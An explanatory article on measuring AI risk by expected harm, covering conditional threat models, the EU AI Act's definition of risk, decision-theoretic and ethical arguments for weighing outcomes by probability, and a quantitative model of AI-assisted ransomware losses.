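# Assessing AI Risk by Expected Harm When Outcomes Are Uncertain

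## What it means to assess AI risk in expectation

AI risk assessment means judging how much harm AI systems could do and how likely that harm is, so that developers and governments can decide what to do about it. Much of this harm has not happened yet. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review with more than 100 expert contributors, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that criminals already use AI for scams, fraud and blackmail. Investigators can study those cases, but other risks remain uncertain and could be severe. Bengio, Clare and colleagues call the resulting problem the "evidence dilemma" because a government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

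Assessing risk in expectation is one way to work under that dilemma. The assessor lists the possible outcomes, gives each a probability, and weights the harm in each by its probability. This makes it possible to assess a risk before the harm occurs, without relying on a single forecast. But the assessor must often assign probabilities to events without precedent.

Assessors usually work on one threat model at a time. A threat model is a systematic account of a particular mechanism by which AI could cause serious harm. In the power-seeking threat model, for instance, highly capable AI systems acquire power and use it to kill or disempower humanity. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) describes another mechanism, in which harms such as disinformation, cyberattacks and inequality worsen one another until they cause an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's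 long-term potential, by extinction or otherwise. Security specialists tend to use the term more narrowly. Bengio and colleagues define threat modelling as a process for finding vulnerabilities in an AI model or system and anticipating how they could lead to harm. Bales's definition also covers harms that could arise without a flaw in any one system, such as AI pushing up unemployment.

A threat model describes how serious harm could plausibly happen, without predicting that it will. Bales compares it with risk modelling at NASA, where engineers study how a space mission could go severely wrong. They do not have to prove that a failure will happen, only that it is plausible enough to deserve exploration or mitigation. That standard is good for deciding which threat models to study, but not for deciding how much weight to give each one, because "plausible" can cover both a one-in-three chance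 and a one-in-a-thousand chance. Expected harm is one way to distinguish such cases.

### Realised, forecast and expected harm

Suppose a company is about to release an AI system. Its assessors conclude that there is a 5% chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people and a 95% chance that the system harms nobody. Three measures of harm give different numbers for this release.

Realised harm is harm that has actually occurred. Here it will be either 0 deaths or 1,000, and nobody can know which until afterwards. The forecast outcome is the single outcome judged most likely, which is 0 deaths. Expected harm is the sum of the possible harms, each multiplied by its probability:

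E[L] = Σ pᵢ × Lᵢ = (0.95 × 0) + (0.05 × 1,000) = 50 deaths

L stands for the loss, Lᵢ for the loss in outcome i, and pᵢ for the probability of that outcome. The outcomes must not overlap and must cover every possibility, including the one in which nothing goes wrong, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

The figure of 50 deaths is a weight to put on the prospect of an accident. It would be absurd as a prediction, because no possible outcome of this release is exactly 50 deaths. Its use is clearer when there are many such releases. Suppose twenty systems each have an independent 5% chance of the same accident. The most likely outcome for each system is 0 deaths, so forecasting each one separately and adding the forecasts gives a total of 0. That total is the wrong forecast for the group, because the chance of at least one accident is about 64% and the most likely number of accidents is one.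 Expected harms can be added correctly, so the expected harm for the group is twenty times 50, or 1,000 deaths.

The measures can also rank prospects in opposite orders.

| Prospect | Forecast outcome | Expected harm | Realised harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of 1,000 deaths | 0 | 50 | 0 or 1,000 |
| 10 deaths for certain | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 9% chance of 100 deaths and 1% chance of 10,000 | 0 | 109 | 0, 100 or 10,000 |

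The certain loss of 10 lives has the worst forecast outcome of the three prospects but the lowest expected harm. In the last row, the outcome with a 1% chance contributes 100 of the 109 expected deaths, so an assessor who dropped it as too unlikely to matter would leave out most of the expected harm.

The losses should also be compared with a baseline. Bales points out that accidents happen without AI too, so AI makes matters worse only if it causes more accidental harm than the systems it replaces. AI could cause more harm even with fewer errors if each failure brought down a whole interconnected system. Bengio and colleagues use the term marginal risk for how much releasing a model increases risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. If the company's older system carried a 2% chance of the same accident, its expected harm was 20 deaths, so replacing it adds 30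 expected deaths rather than 50.

### Good decisions that end badly

Realised harm is a poor guide to whether a decision was sound, because the harm occurs only after the decision. Philosophers and economists distinguish judging a choice ex ante, by its prospects before the outcome is known, from judging it ex post, by the outcome itself.

Imagine a health service that installs a diagnostic system. Based on good evidence, its managers expect the system to save 200 lives a year and estimate a one in 10,000 chance each year of a failure that kills 1,000 patients, which is an expected harm of 0.1 deaths a year. The failure happens in the first year. The realised harm is terrible, but installing the system was still a good choice given what the managers knew. Now imagine that the company in the earlier example releases its system for a small gain in revenue, with a 5% chance of killing 1,000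 people. Even if nobody dies, the release was reckless given what the company knew at the time.

This defence applies only if the decision-maker's probabilities were reasonable given the evidence, and a disaster in the first year is a reason to suspect that "one in 10,000" was not. Investigators should re-examine the estimate before they excuse the decision.

The central claim of the polycrisis model is that harms operating together will do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone. In stating it, Bales faces the same choice between describing what will happen and describing the prospects. Bales writes in a footnote that the worry is about interactions actually making things worse, but because "we lack a crystal ball" the assessment has to consider expected harm.

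Suppose that two AI harms would each cause 100 units of harm alone. There is a 90% chance that they don't affect each other, for a total of 200, and a 10% chance that they make each other worse, for a total of 5,000. The expected total is (0.9 × 200) + (0.1 × 5,000) = 680. The statement "these harms will make each other worse" is probably false as a forecast, but it is true as a statement about expected harm, because the possibility of interaction more than triples the expected total, from 200 to 680. Objecting that the interaction will probably never occur addresses only the forecast.

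Bales offers no such figures and says the paper does not show that a catastrophic polycrisis is more likely than not. Bales grants that some interactions would reduce harm, as when a dramatic accident leads to careful regulation of AI, but sets them aside to study the severe scenarios. That is a fair way to show that a threat model deserves attention, but a calculation of expected harm would also have to include the favourable outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

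### Conditional threat models

Any threat model about future AI has to deal with uncertainty about the future. Bales distinguishes two ways of doing so. The modeller can assess how plausible certain claims about the future are and build that uncertainty into the result, or assume the claims are true and assess the risk given them, which makes the threat model conditional.

Bales takes the conditional route, with three main assumptions:

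- Power stays spread among many humans and human institutions, and no single actor comes to dominate the world.
- Change speeds up but remains slow enough for people to engage with it, at least with the help of AI tools.
- AI agents become common, but none has unbounded and insatiable goals, like the imaginary machine that conquers the world to make paperclips.

Bales also assumes that AI will rapidly become more sophisticated and more widespread. Bales does not argue for any of these assumptions, beyond calling the scenario plausible enough to prepare for.

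A conditional result is not yet an expected harm. To turn it into one, the assessor multiplies it by the probability of the condition, then adds what happens if the condition fails. With C for the condition:

E[L] = P(C) × E[L | C] + P(not C) × E[L | not C]

The vertical bar means "given". Suppose the 5% chance of 1,000 deaths applies only if electricity companies let the AI system run the grid without human operators, and there is a 40% chance that they will. The conditional expected harm is 50 deaths, which adds 0.4 × 50 = 20 deaths to the total. If the expected harm with human operators in place is 10 deaths, that case adds 0.6 × 10 = 6, so the total expected harm is 26 deaths.

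People can easily forget to multiply by a condition's probability when the condition has several parts that each look safe. If the first of three assumptions has an 80% chance of holding, and each of the others has an 80% chance given those before it, the chance that all three hold is about 51%. A result that depends on all three should then get about half the weight it would get if they were certain. The same multiplication can resolve an apparent disagreement. An expert who puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% given rapid AI progress and another who puts it at 3% overall may hold the same view, if both think rapid progress has a 30% chance and see no risk without it.

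The opposite mistake is to assume that AI is harmless if Bales's assumptions fail. Those assumptions exclude a world controlled by one all-powerful actor, a transformation within days or hours, and an insatiable AI agent, all of which other writers on AI have feared. Multiplying Bales's conditional risk by the probability that the assumptions hold would give the risk from only one threat model, and the total risk from AI could be much larger.

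An assessor also has to specify what the condition covers and for how long. Bales's assumptions describe the situation in which the harms begin, and they need not continue to hold along the possible routes to catastrophe. For example, power may become extremely concentrated in a world that started with many centres of power. Bales notes that even a short period in which the assumptions hold might matter. The assessor therefore multiplies by the probability that the world passes through such a period, which is higher than the probability that it stays that way permanently.

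### The same idea in law

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, defines risk by the same two factors. Article 3(2), as given on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, describes risk as the "combination" of the probability of harm and its severity. EU lawmakers had already used nearly the same words for consumer products in the 2023 general product safety regulation, according to the European Union Agency for Railways' *Risk* entry. The AI Act already applies in part and will take full effect in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). Lawmakers amended the Act in 2026, but the amending text on EUR-Lex does not change the definition of risk.

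The Act treats realised harm separately from risk. It defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction that leads to harm such as a death or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The company's system in the earlier example would pose a risk from the day of its release, but would cause a serious incident only if the accident happened.

The Act's wording does not give a formula, because "combination" need not mean multiplication. Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati connect the definition with expectation in *AI-related Risk and Uncertainty*. They write that a typical risk assessment weights the magnitude of an unwanted event's consequences by the event's probability, so a large harm can make up for a low probability. *Operationalizing ‘Risk’ as a Legal and Computational Concept under the EU AI Act*, a KASTEL research project with Carnegie Mellon University,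 starts from a difficulty with that reading. The definition implies quantification, but the Act also covers risks to fundamental rights, which call for a qualitative view because harms such as an unfair court judgment are hard to measure in units of loss.

Zanotti and colleagues argue that, with general-purpose systems, an assessor can often foresee an outcome without being able to say how likely it is. For example, anyone can predict that somebody will try to trick a code-writing model into producing malware, but it is unclear what probability to assign to that before the model is widely used. When the uncertainty is less severe, they mention using intervals instead of single probabilities, and the formula works with those too. If the chance of the 1,000-death accident is between 1% and 10%, the expected harm is between 10 and 100 deaths. If even an interval would be a guess, the formula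 still gives a result, but that result is no more reliable than the guess.

Regulators ask companies to estimate risk even when outcomes are uncertain. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the EU's Code of Practice requires companies that provide the most advanced AI models to develop risk scenarios, test the model for each risk they have identified, model how the scenarios might unfold after release, and then estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk.

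### The steps of an assessment

In a full assessment in expectation, the assessor first needs a reason to weigh outcomes by their probability, and then breaks the threat model into events and losses that people can estimate. Experts or AI forecasters supply the probabilities, and the record of past incidents helps to correct them. The assessor then accounts for how harms interact, and after that for errors in the model and for outcomes so extreme that they outweigh all the others. The assessor, or whoever commissioned the work, decides what to do only after these steps.

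## Why decision theory weighs outcomes by their probability

The formula for expected harm treats a 5% chance of 1,000 deaths as equal to 50 certain deaths. Someone could instead plan only for the most likely outcome, or only for the worst. The main arguments for weighing outcomes by their probability come from decision theory, the study of how a person's beliefs and desires should together guide their choices. Philosophers and economists developed these arguments for expected utility, of which expected harm is a special case.

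### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out what a person's preferences between gambles must be like if that person is to count as maximising an expected value. They called the gambles lotteries, and assumed that the probabilities are known, as they are in roulette. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) lists four conditions, or axioms:

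- Completeness: the person can compare any two lotteries, and either prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: anyone who finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, also finds C at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if A is worse than B and B is worse than C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. No outcome is so bad that the person would refuse every gamble that includes it, however small its probability.
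- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, then a 30% chance of B and a 70% chance of C is at least as good as a 30% chance of A and a 70% chance of C. The same holds for any other percentages, and it doesn't matter what C is.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there are numbers for the outcomes, called utilities, such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility:

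EU = Σ pᵢ × u(Oᵢ)

Here u(Oᵢ) is the utility of outcome i. The preferences fix these numbers except for the zero point and the size of the unit, which are as arbitrary as the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit.

A health minister's utilities for 0, 10 and 1,000 deaths can be worked out from how the minister compares risks. We can set the utility of 0 deaths at 0 and that of 1,000 deaths at −1,000. The utility of 10 deaths then depends on what chance of 1,000 deaths, with no deaths otherwise, the minister considers exactly as bad as 10 certain deaths. If the answer is 1%, the utility of 10 deaths is −10. Another minister might answer 0.2%, which makes the utility −2 and 1,000 deaths 500 times as bad as 10. Both ministers can satisfy all four axioms.

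Anyone whose preferences obey the axioms chooses as if maximising an expected utility, so nobody has to assume that weighing by probability is correct. But the theorem only describes the pattern of a person's choices. The article on expected utility in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* notes that the same choices could also come from someone who does not maximise expected utility and whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability. A risk assessor starts from a quantity, such as deaths, that exists apart from anyone's preferences, and the theorem does not show that choices should follow the expected value of that quantity.

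### Savage's probabilities

People making real decisions are rarely given the probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a mountaineer who has good weather statistics for the region but still has to judge whether they apply to the day of the climb. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage dealt with such cases by deriving probabilities, as well as utilities, from preferences.

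Savage started from the idea that people's bets reveal their beliefs. Someone who would rather win a prize if it rains tomorrow than win the same prize if a coin lands heads must think rain more likely than heads. This inference works only if the size of the prize doesn't affect which event the person would rather bet on, and the prize is worth the same in either event. Savage made both conditions axioms. He also included the sure-thing principle, a relative of independence, which holds that a person choosing between two acts should ignore any circumstances in which both lead to the same outcome.

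Comparisons like these can give numerical probabilities. Three coin tosses have eight equally likely sequences. If the person would rather bet on rain than on a set of three sequences, but would rather bet on a set of four than on rain, the person's probability of rain is between 3/8 and 1/2. More tosses narrow the range. Savage proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy all his axioms maximises expected utility under exactly one set of probabilities.

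Savage's proof requires preferences over some very strange acts. R. Duncan Luce and Patrick Suppes objected in 1965 that, for every outcome, Savage needs an act that produces it in all circumstances. One such act would bring total bliss to everyone even if a meteor wiped out humanity. Savage's theory also works only if the person's choice doesn't affect the probabilities of the circumstances. This makes it hard to apply to a smoker who is wondering how long they will live, because choosing to keep smoking affects those probabilities.

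Richard Jeffrey's 1965 theory avoids both problems by using the probability of each outcome given the act. This suits risk assessment because a company's precautions change the probability of an accident. But preferences that satisfy Jeffrey's axioms may fit more than one set of probabilities.

### What the theorems leave open

Savage's axioms test whether a person's preferences are consistent, but a consistent person can be badly wrong. One person may put the chance of a catastrophe at one in three and another at one in a million, and both can satisfy every axiom. To decide between these estimates, an assessor needs evidence about the catastrophe. The assessor also needs a good list of what could happen, which Savage took for granted.

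The theorems also don't show that utility is linear in deaths, that is, that each additional death is as bad as the one before. Expected harm measured in deaths treats the utility of an outcome as minus the number of deaths. The minister who answered 1% has this kind of utility function, at least for the three outcomes in the example. The minister who answered 0.2% does not, so maximising expected utility will sometimes lead that minister to reject the option with the fewest expected deaths.

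Daniel Bernoulli drew a similar distinction for money in 1738. He argued that a rich man could sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for a lottery ticket with an even chance of winning 20,000, but that a pauper could not. The ticket pays 10,000 ducats on average, but going without 9,000 would hurt the pauper much more. Bernoulli concluded that an extra ducat is worth less to someone who already has many.

People disagree about whether each additional death should count for more or less than the one before. A planner might think that harm grows faster than the number of deaths, because a hospital system can cope with 10 deaths but 1,000 would destroy it. The usual reason for counting every death equally is the moral argument that a death is just as bad for the person who dies, however many others die too. That is a good reason to use expected deaths as the default measure, but it doesn't come from the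 axioms, so an assessor has to defend it separately.

### The long-run argument

An older argument supports expected value without any axioms. According to the law of large numbers, when someone repeats the same independent gamble many times, the average result is very likely to be close to the expected value. Suppose companies release 10,000 AI systems, each with an independent 5% risk of killing 1,000 people. There is about a 98% chance that the average number of deaths per release will be within 5 of the expected 50. A regulator who minimised expected deaths across so many releases would almost certainly come close to minimising actual deaths.

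The argument is already weak with only twenty releases, because the average will be 0 if there is no accident, 50 after one accident and 100 after two. It also depends on the outcomes being independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions antibiotics, where one failed course of treatment makes the next more likely to fail because resistant bacteria spread. AI systems that share a flaw would also tend to fail together, and then the average over even 10,000 releases might be as hard to predict as the average over a handful.

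The argument from long-run averages fails completely for a catastrophe that can happen only once. Suppose the chance of human extinction is 1% in each decade. Humanity would have about a 37% chance of surviving 100 decades, but nobody could ever record an average number of extinctions close to the expected value. Humanity can go extinct at most once, and after that there are no further decades over which to average.

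A defender of the argument might reply that governments take many different decisions, so good and bad luck even out across them. That can happen if no single risk dominates the total. A government that takes 1,000 independent decisions, each with a 1% chance of killing 100 people, can expect about 1,000 deaths, and the actual number will probably be between 400 and 1,600. If it takes one more decision, with a 1% chance of killing ten million people, the expected total rises to 101,000 deaths, but the actual total will almost certainly be either near 1,000 or above ten million.

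### Arguments that apply to a single choice

*Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on rival theories, notes that long-run arguments have fallen somewhat out of favour. The remaining arguments support the axioms directly, so they also apply to one-off choices.

Some arguments for decision theory's rules show that a person who breaks one can be led into a certain loss. For example, a person might find B at least as good as A and C at least as good as B, but strictly prefer A to C. Starting with A, this person will trade it for B, trade B for C, and then pay a little to swap C for A, ending up with A again and less money. Philosophers call this a money pump and use it to defend transitivity, the rule this person breaks.

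A similar argument explains why probabilities should add up to 1. Someone who thinks an accident has a 60% chance of happening and a 60% chance of not happening should be willing to pay $60 for a ticket that pays $100 if the accident happens, and $60 for another that pays $100 if it doesn't. The two tickets cost $120 together and pay $100 in either case, so the buyer is certain to lose $20.

Such trades are meant to show that the person's judgements conflict, whether or not anyone offers them in practice. The philosopher Larry Temkin still rejects transitivity, arguing that different features may matter in different comparisons. For example, speed might matter when comparing two cars, but safety when comparing one of them with a third. John Broome replies that transitivity is part of what "better than" means.

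Independence is harder to defend. In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described choices in which many reasonable people violate it. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia, someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets:

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| L2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| L3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| L4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

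Many people prefer L2 to L1 because it guarantees $2,400. They also prefer L3 to L4, because they may win nothing either way and L3 has the larger prize. No utilities fit both preferences. Once the identical results for tickets 35–100 cancel out, preferring L2 to L1 means that 0.34 × u($2,400) is greater than 0.33 × u($2,500) + 0.01 × u($0), while preferring L3 to L4 means that 0.34 × u($2,400) is the smaller of the two.

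The economist Peter Hammond defended independence by asking what happens when someone with Allais's preferences chooses in stages. Suppose the person first learns whether the ticket is numbered 35–100, and has to choose only if it isn't. The choice is then between $2,400 for certain and a 33/34 chance of $2,500, whether the game began as L1 against L2 or as L3 against L4. But the person planned to take the certain money in the first game and the gamble in the second. If only future prospects matter, they must choose the same way in both games and so abandon one of the plans. Hammond showed that only people who maximise expected utility, and who update their beliefs by the standard rule of probability, can always carry out the plan that looked best at the start.

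Mark Machina and Edward McClennen, who defend preferences like Allais's, reply that a person can stick to the original plan. But it is hard to explain why someone would choose an option they no longer prefer. If keeping to plans matters to that person, it should already count as part of the outcome. Broome similarly suggests that, in Allais's gambles, winning nothing after turning down a certain $2,400 could be a worse outcome than winning nothing in L3, because of the regret. The preferences would then fit expected utility. But if every apparent violation can be redescribed like this, the axioms no longer rule out any preferences.

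Lara Buchak rejects the independence axiom and lets the weight of an outcome depend partly on what else could have happened. Richard Pettigrew and Rachael Briggs object that only people who maximise expected utility are rational, and Briggs adds that Buchak's agents lose a useful way of simplifying their decisions. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak replies that neither argument succeeds.

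Independence is therefore a contested standard, so an assessor should not present expected utility as the only rational rule. But neither Allais's examples nor Buchak's theory supports planning only for the most likely outcome. People who choose L2 over L1 do so because they give great weight to a 1% chance of winning nothing.

### Ex ante and ex post when many people are at risk

The theorems concern one person's preferences. A risk to the public affects many people, and their utilities are not automatically comparable because each person's preferences set a separate scale. Anyone assessing such a risk must decide how to combine gains and losses across people as well as across possible outcomes, and the result can depend on which is done first.

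In this debate, "ex ante" and "ex post" mean something slightly different from judging a decision before or after its result. An ex ante assessor works out each person's expected welfare and then combines the results into a judgement about society. An ex post assessor judges society's welfare in each possible outcome and then takes the expected value. Both do this before anyone knows what will happen. With W for the rule that combines people's welfare, u₁ to uₙ, the two approaches are:

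Ex ante: W(E[u₁], …, E[uₙ])

Ex post: E[W(u₁, …, uₙ)]

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi found conditions under which it makes no difference whether we first sum utilities across people or first take each person's expected utility over the possible outcomes. He assumed that each individual's preferences follow expected utility, that society's preferences do too, and that society respects any preference all its members share (the Pareto principle). He proved that social welfare must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities, and impartiality makes the weights equal. The order does not matter because the expected value of a sum equals the sum of the expected values.

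A simple sum also leaves no room for caring about how welfare is distributed. Fleurbaey (2006), in *Assessing risky social decisions*, describes Harsanyi's result as, in effect, an impossibility theorem for egalitarians, and illustrates the problem with two people, Ann and Bob. In terms of a prize and a fair coin, the three prospects are:

| Prospect | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Ann gets the prize | Ann wins | Ann wins |
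| The coin decides between them | Ann wins | Bob wins |
| Shared luck | Both win | Neither wins |

The expected number of winners is one in each row, so Harsanyi's sum ranks all three equally. An ex ante egalitarian prefers the coin toss to giving Ann the prize, but is indifferent between the coin toss and shared luck, since Ann and Bob each have a 50% chance of winning in both. An ex post egalitarian prefers shared luck because Ann and Bob end up equal, but is indifferent between giving Ann the prize and tossing the coin, since either way one wins and the other loses. Fleurbaey notes that, intuitively, each row is better than the one above it.

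The economist Peter Diamond used the first two rows against Harsanyi in 1967. If it is equally good for Ann or Bob to win, then by independence a coin toss between them is no better than either result. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives Bob a fair chance, and concluded that society's preferences need not follow expected utility. Hammond answered that, by this reasoning, no one could ever hand over the prize, because once Ann wins the toss, Bob again has no chance and fairness seems to call for another toss. Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal later avoided this regress by making the decision depend on whether a fair toss had already taken place.

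Fleurbaey takes the ex post side and asks the reader to imagine a device with the winner's name already written on it. An impartial judge doesn't care whether the name is Ann or Bob, so it should make no difference if the name is unreadable. A coin toss is much the same, because one person is going to win and the judge merely doesn't know who. An impartial judge can therefore reach the same verdict as someone who knows everything, and Fleurbaey argues that the judge should do so. Fleurbaey accepts that it would be worse to choose Ann out of favouritism, because she is the niece of the king's butler, and removes that complication by supposing that an earlier coin toss selected her.

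*Assessing risky social situations* (Fleurbaey, 2009) uses the example of climate change to argue against ex ante egalitarianism. Suppose the climate will change in one of two ways, one of which helps people at high latitudes and hurts those at low latitudes, while the other does the reverse. Either way, the final distribution of welfare will be much worse than without the change. But if nobody's expected welfare falls, an ex ante egalitarian has to call the change harmless while knowing the result will be bad. This is a serious objection for anyone assessing a large technological change with unpredictable winners and losers.

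Fleurbaey's own method replaces each possible outcome with the equal level of welfare that would be just as good overall, then takes the expected value of those levels. For example, suppose winning is worth 1 and losing 0, and the equal level is found by averaging the square roots of people's welfare and squaring the result. An outcome with one winner and one loser then counts as 0.25, so giving Ann the prize and tossing a coin for it both score 0.25, while an even chance that both people win or both lose scores 0.5. When everyone is certain to share the same fate, the method gives the same value as each person's expected welfare. Its drawback is that it can be hard to assess one group separately from the rest of the population. Under some versions, a judgement about people alive today would have to take account of the welfare of the dead.

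*Contractualism and social risk* (Frick, 2015) defends the ex ante approach on different grounds. Under contractualism, the moral theory associated with T. M. Scanlon, a policy must be justifiable to each person individually, so small benefits to many people can't be added up to outweigh a large burden on one. Scanlon's original version compared the burdens people would actually suffer, which makes ordinary public risks hard to justify. If a policy gives millions of people a modest benefit but will foreseeably kill someone, that person's complaint is much stronger than anyone else's.

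Frick instead compares people's prospects at the time of the decision. A vaccine with a tiny risk of death may be the best option for every child who receives it, even if some child will almost certainly die. Each parent can then accept the policy for their own child's sake. To stop this reasoning from justifying too much, Frick requires each step of a policy to be justifiable when somebody carries it out. A lottery that selects one person for a deadly medical experiment might improve everyone's prospects beforehand, but nobody could justify the experiment to the person selected.

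Critics object that Frick's view reintroduces aggregation, because a person's prospects combine the good and bad outcomes that different people will experience. Frick holds that morality includes more than contractualist complaints, so other reasons can outweigh them.

### One certain death or a 1% chance of a hundred

A group of 100 people could face either of two hazards. The first is certain to kill exactly one of them. The second has a 1% chance of killing all 100 and otherwise kills nobody. The expected number of deaths is one in both cases, but people who agree on these probabilities can still disagree about which hazard is worse.

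| Way of judging | Worse hazard | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | Neither | 1 × 1 = 0.01 × 100 |
| Expected utility, with harm equal to deaths squared | The 1% chance | Expected harm is 100 rather than 1 |
| Ex ante, victim unknown | Neither | Each person has a 1% risk either way |
| Ex ante, victim known | The certain death | One person has a 100% risk instead of 1% |
| Fleurbaey's method, with square roots | The certain death | It scores 0.9801 rather than 0.99 |

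The last row counts survival as 1 and death as 0. The 1% chance ranks higher there because the whole group lives or dies together, while the certain death leaves one person much worse off than the others.

For an ex ante assessor, the choice between the two hazards depends on whether anyone knows who will die. If the victim is equally likely to be any of the 100, nobody has a stronger complaint against one hazard than against the other. Once a test reveals that the victim will be Bob, Frick's approach favours giving everyone a 1% risk instead, since Bob's risk falls by 99 percentage points while everybody else's rises by one. It would favour this even if the shared risk were 2%, with two expected deaths instead of one. Thomas Schelling observed in 1968 that the public is similarly much more willing to rescue identified people than to prevent a larger number of future deaths. From an impartial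 ex post point of view, learning that the victim is Bob makes no difference, because one person was going to die anyway.

In *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, Francis (2024) challenges the most popular versions of both approaches and argues that preventing a small risk of serious harm to many people should sometimes take priority.

Many people have the opposite concern and would accept the certain death to avoid any chance of losing all 100. Ralph Keeney called this preference catastrophe avoidance in 1980 and showed that it conflicts with spreading risk fairly, if society follows expected utility and cares only about the number of deaths. Fleurbaey's version with two people shows why:

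| Hazard to two people | No deaths | One death | Two deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob certainly dies | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Each has a separate 50% risk | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Both live or both die | 50% | 0% | 50% |

Fairness seems to favour separate risks over certain death for Bob. Moving from the first row to the second makes no deaths and two deaths each 25 percentage points more likely, and one death 50 points less likely. Moving from the second row to the third changes the probabilities by the same amounts. Expected utility is linear in the probabilities, so if the first move is an improvement, the second must be too. Society would then have to prefer the shared risk to Bob's certain death, which violates catastrophe avoidance.

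Fleurbaey suspects that catastrophe avoidance appeals to people mainly because they imagine further losses, such as a disaster that prevents later generations from existing. The calculation of expected harm should include those losses. Suppose a hazard has a 1% chance of killing 100 people. If they are the last speakers of a language, there is also a 1% chance that the language will be lost. If they are the last human beings, there is a 1% chance that there will be no future generations. The expected number of deaths is still one, but the expected harm is greater. An assessor who reports only "one expected death" leaves this out. The report should also give the probability of each number of deaths, describe what else would be lost, and state whether anyone can identify the victims in advance.

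## Breaking a threat model into probabilities and losses

Few people could directly estimate how much damage AI-assisted ransomware will do next year. It is easier to estimate how many criminal groups are active, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much a victim loses. Assessors therefore break a threat model into events and losses that experts can judge one at a time, then combine the estimates.

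*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) divides risk modeling into scenario building, which lays out the causal steps from a source of danger to a harm, and risk estimation, which attaches a likelihood and a severity to those steps. The paper notes that published estimates for AI mostly measure only what a model can do. This leaves out much of the calculation, because the harm from a capable model also depends on who uses it, whom they attack and how well the victims defend themselves.

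### A ransomware scenario in six steps

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) proposes a six-step method. The assessor chooses scenarios, builds a model of each, estimates the harm without AI, picks indicators of AI capability, asks experts how AI would change the model's inputs at each level of capability, and combines the answers by simulation. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack.

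They chose the nine scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and attack, then keeping combinations that were realistic, historically common and likely to get worse with AI. In one scenario, a skilled criminal group breaks into a small company, steals and encrypts its data, and demands a ransom. Human experts estimated the effect of AI for this scenario only.

The model of each scenario gives an expected loss per year:

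E[L] = N × A × P × D

N is the number of groups, A the number of attempts each group makes in a year, P the probability that an attempt succeeds, and D the damage from a success. Separating N from A lets the assessor distinguish AI that draws in new criminals from AI that helps existing ones work faster.

The probability of success usually involves the most detail, so Murray and colleagues break it into steps. They take the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of 14 objectives that attackers pursue, such as getting into a network or moving around inside it. They include a step only if failing at it would defeat the whole attack. The probability of success is then a product in which each step is conditional on the ones before:

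P = P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × P(s₃ | s₁, s₂) × …

If five steps have conditional probabilities of 50%, 40%, 50%, 80% and 50%, the chance that all of them succeed is 4%. Suppose a step can be completed in two ways, which work independently, one 30% of the time and the other 20%. An attacker who can try both will complete the step 44% of the time, compared with 25% for an attacker who has to commit to one and picks each equally often.

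It isn't obvious how finely to divide an attack into steps. Narrow questions are easier to answer, and the answers show which step is holding attackers back. But an expert asked a broad question, such as whether a group will get into a network, can consider every method they know of, including some the assessor never listed. Experts who judge narrow steps may each imagine a different attack, and Murray and colleagues warn that the combined estimates may then not describe any coherent attack.

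The estimates without AI come mostly from past cases and statistics, and a cybersecurity expert then reviews the estimates. Murray and colleagues tested one reviewer by falsifying three of twelve probabilities and the reasons given for them, and the reviewer disputed all three. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one person.

No such records exist for future AI, so the method ties each input to a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks. Murray and colleagues use Cybench, which has 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software vulnerabilities. They picked five tasks of increasing difficulty from each. For every task, they asked experts to estimate the input if criminals had an AI that could solve that task and all the easier ones. An assessor can then use a new AI system's benchmark score to find the matching estimate without consulting the experts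 again. But both benchmarks leave out some of the skills that matter, such as deceiving people.

The ransomware scenario has ten inputs and five levels of capability, so each expert had to supply 50 best guesses, with a range and a reason for each. Murray and colleagues approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used a language model to simulate five different experts.

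Some invented round numbers show how the inputs combine:

| Input | Without AI | With AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 120 | 20% |
| Attempts per group per year | 50 | 60 | 20% |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 4% | 5% | 25% |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $220,000 | 10% |
| Expected loss per year | $40 million | $79.2 million | 98% |

The expected loss almost doubles, even though no input rises by more than a quarter. An assessor who looked at each input separately could easily conclude that AI makes little difference.

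Murray and colleagues divide the increase among the inputs by comparing the logarithms of the ratios, since the ratios multiply and their logarithms can be added. By this calculation, about a third of the increase in the table comes from the higher chance of success. In their own results, no single input drives the increase across all nine scenarios. A policy that only made attacks less likely to succeed would therefore leave much of what AI changes unaddressed.

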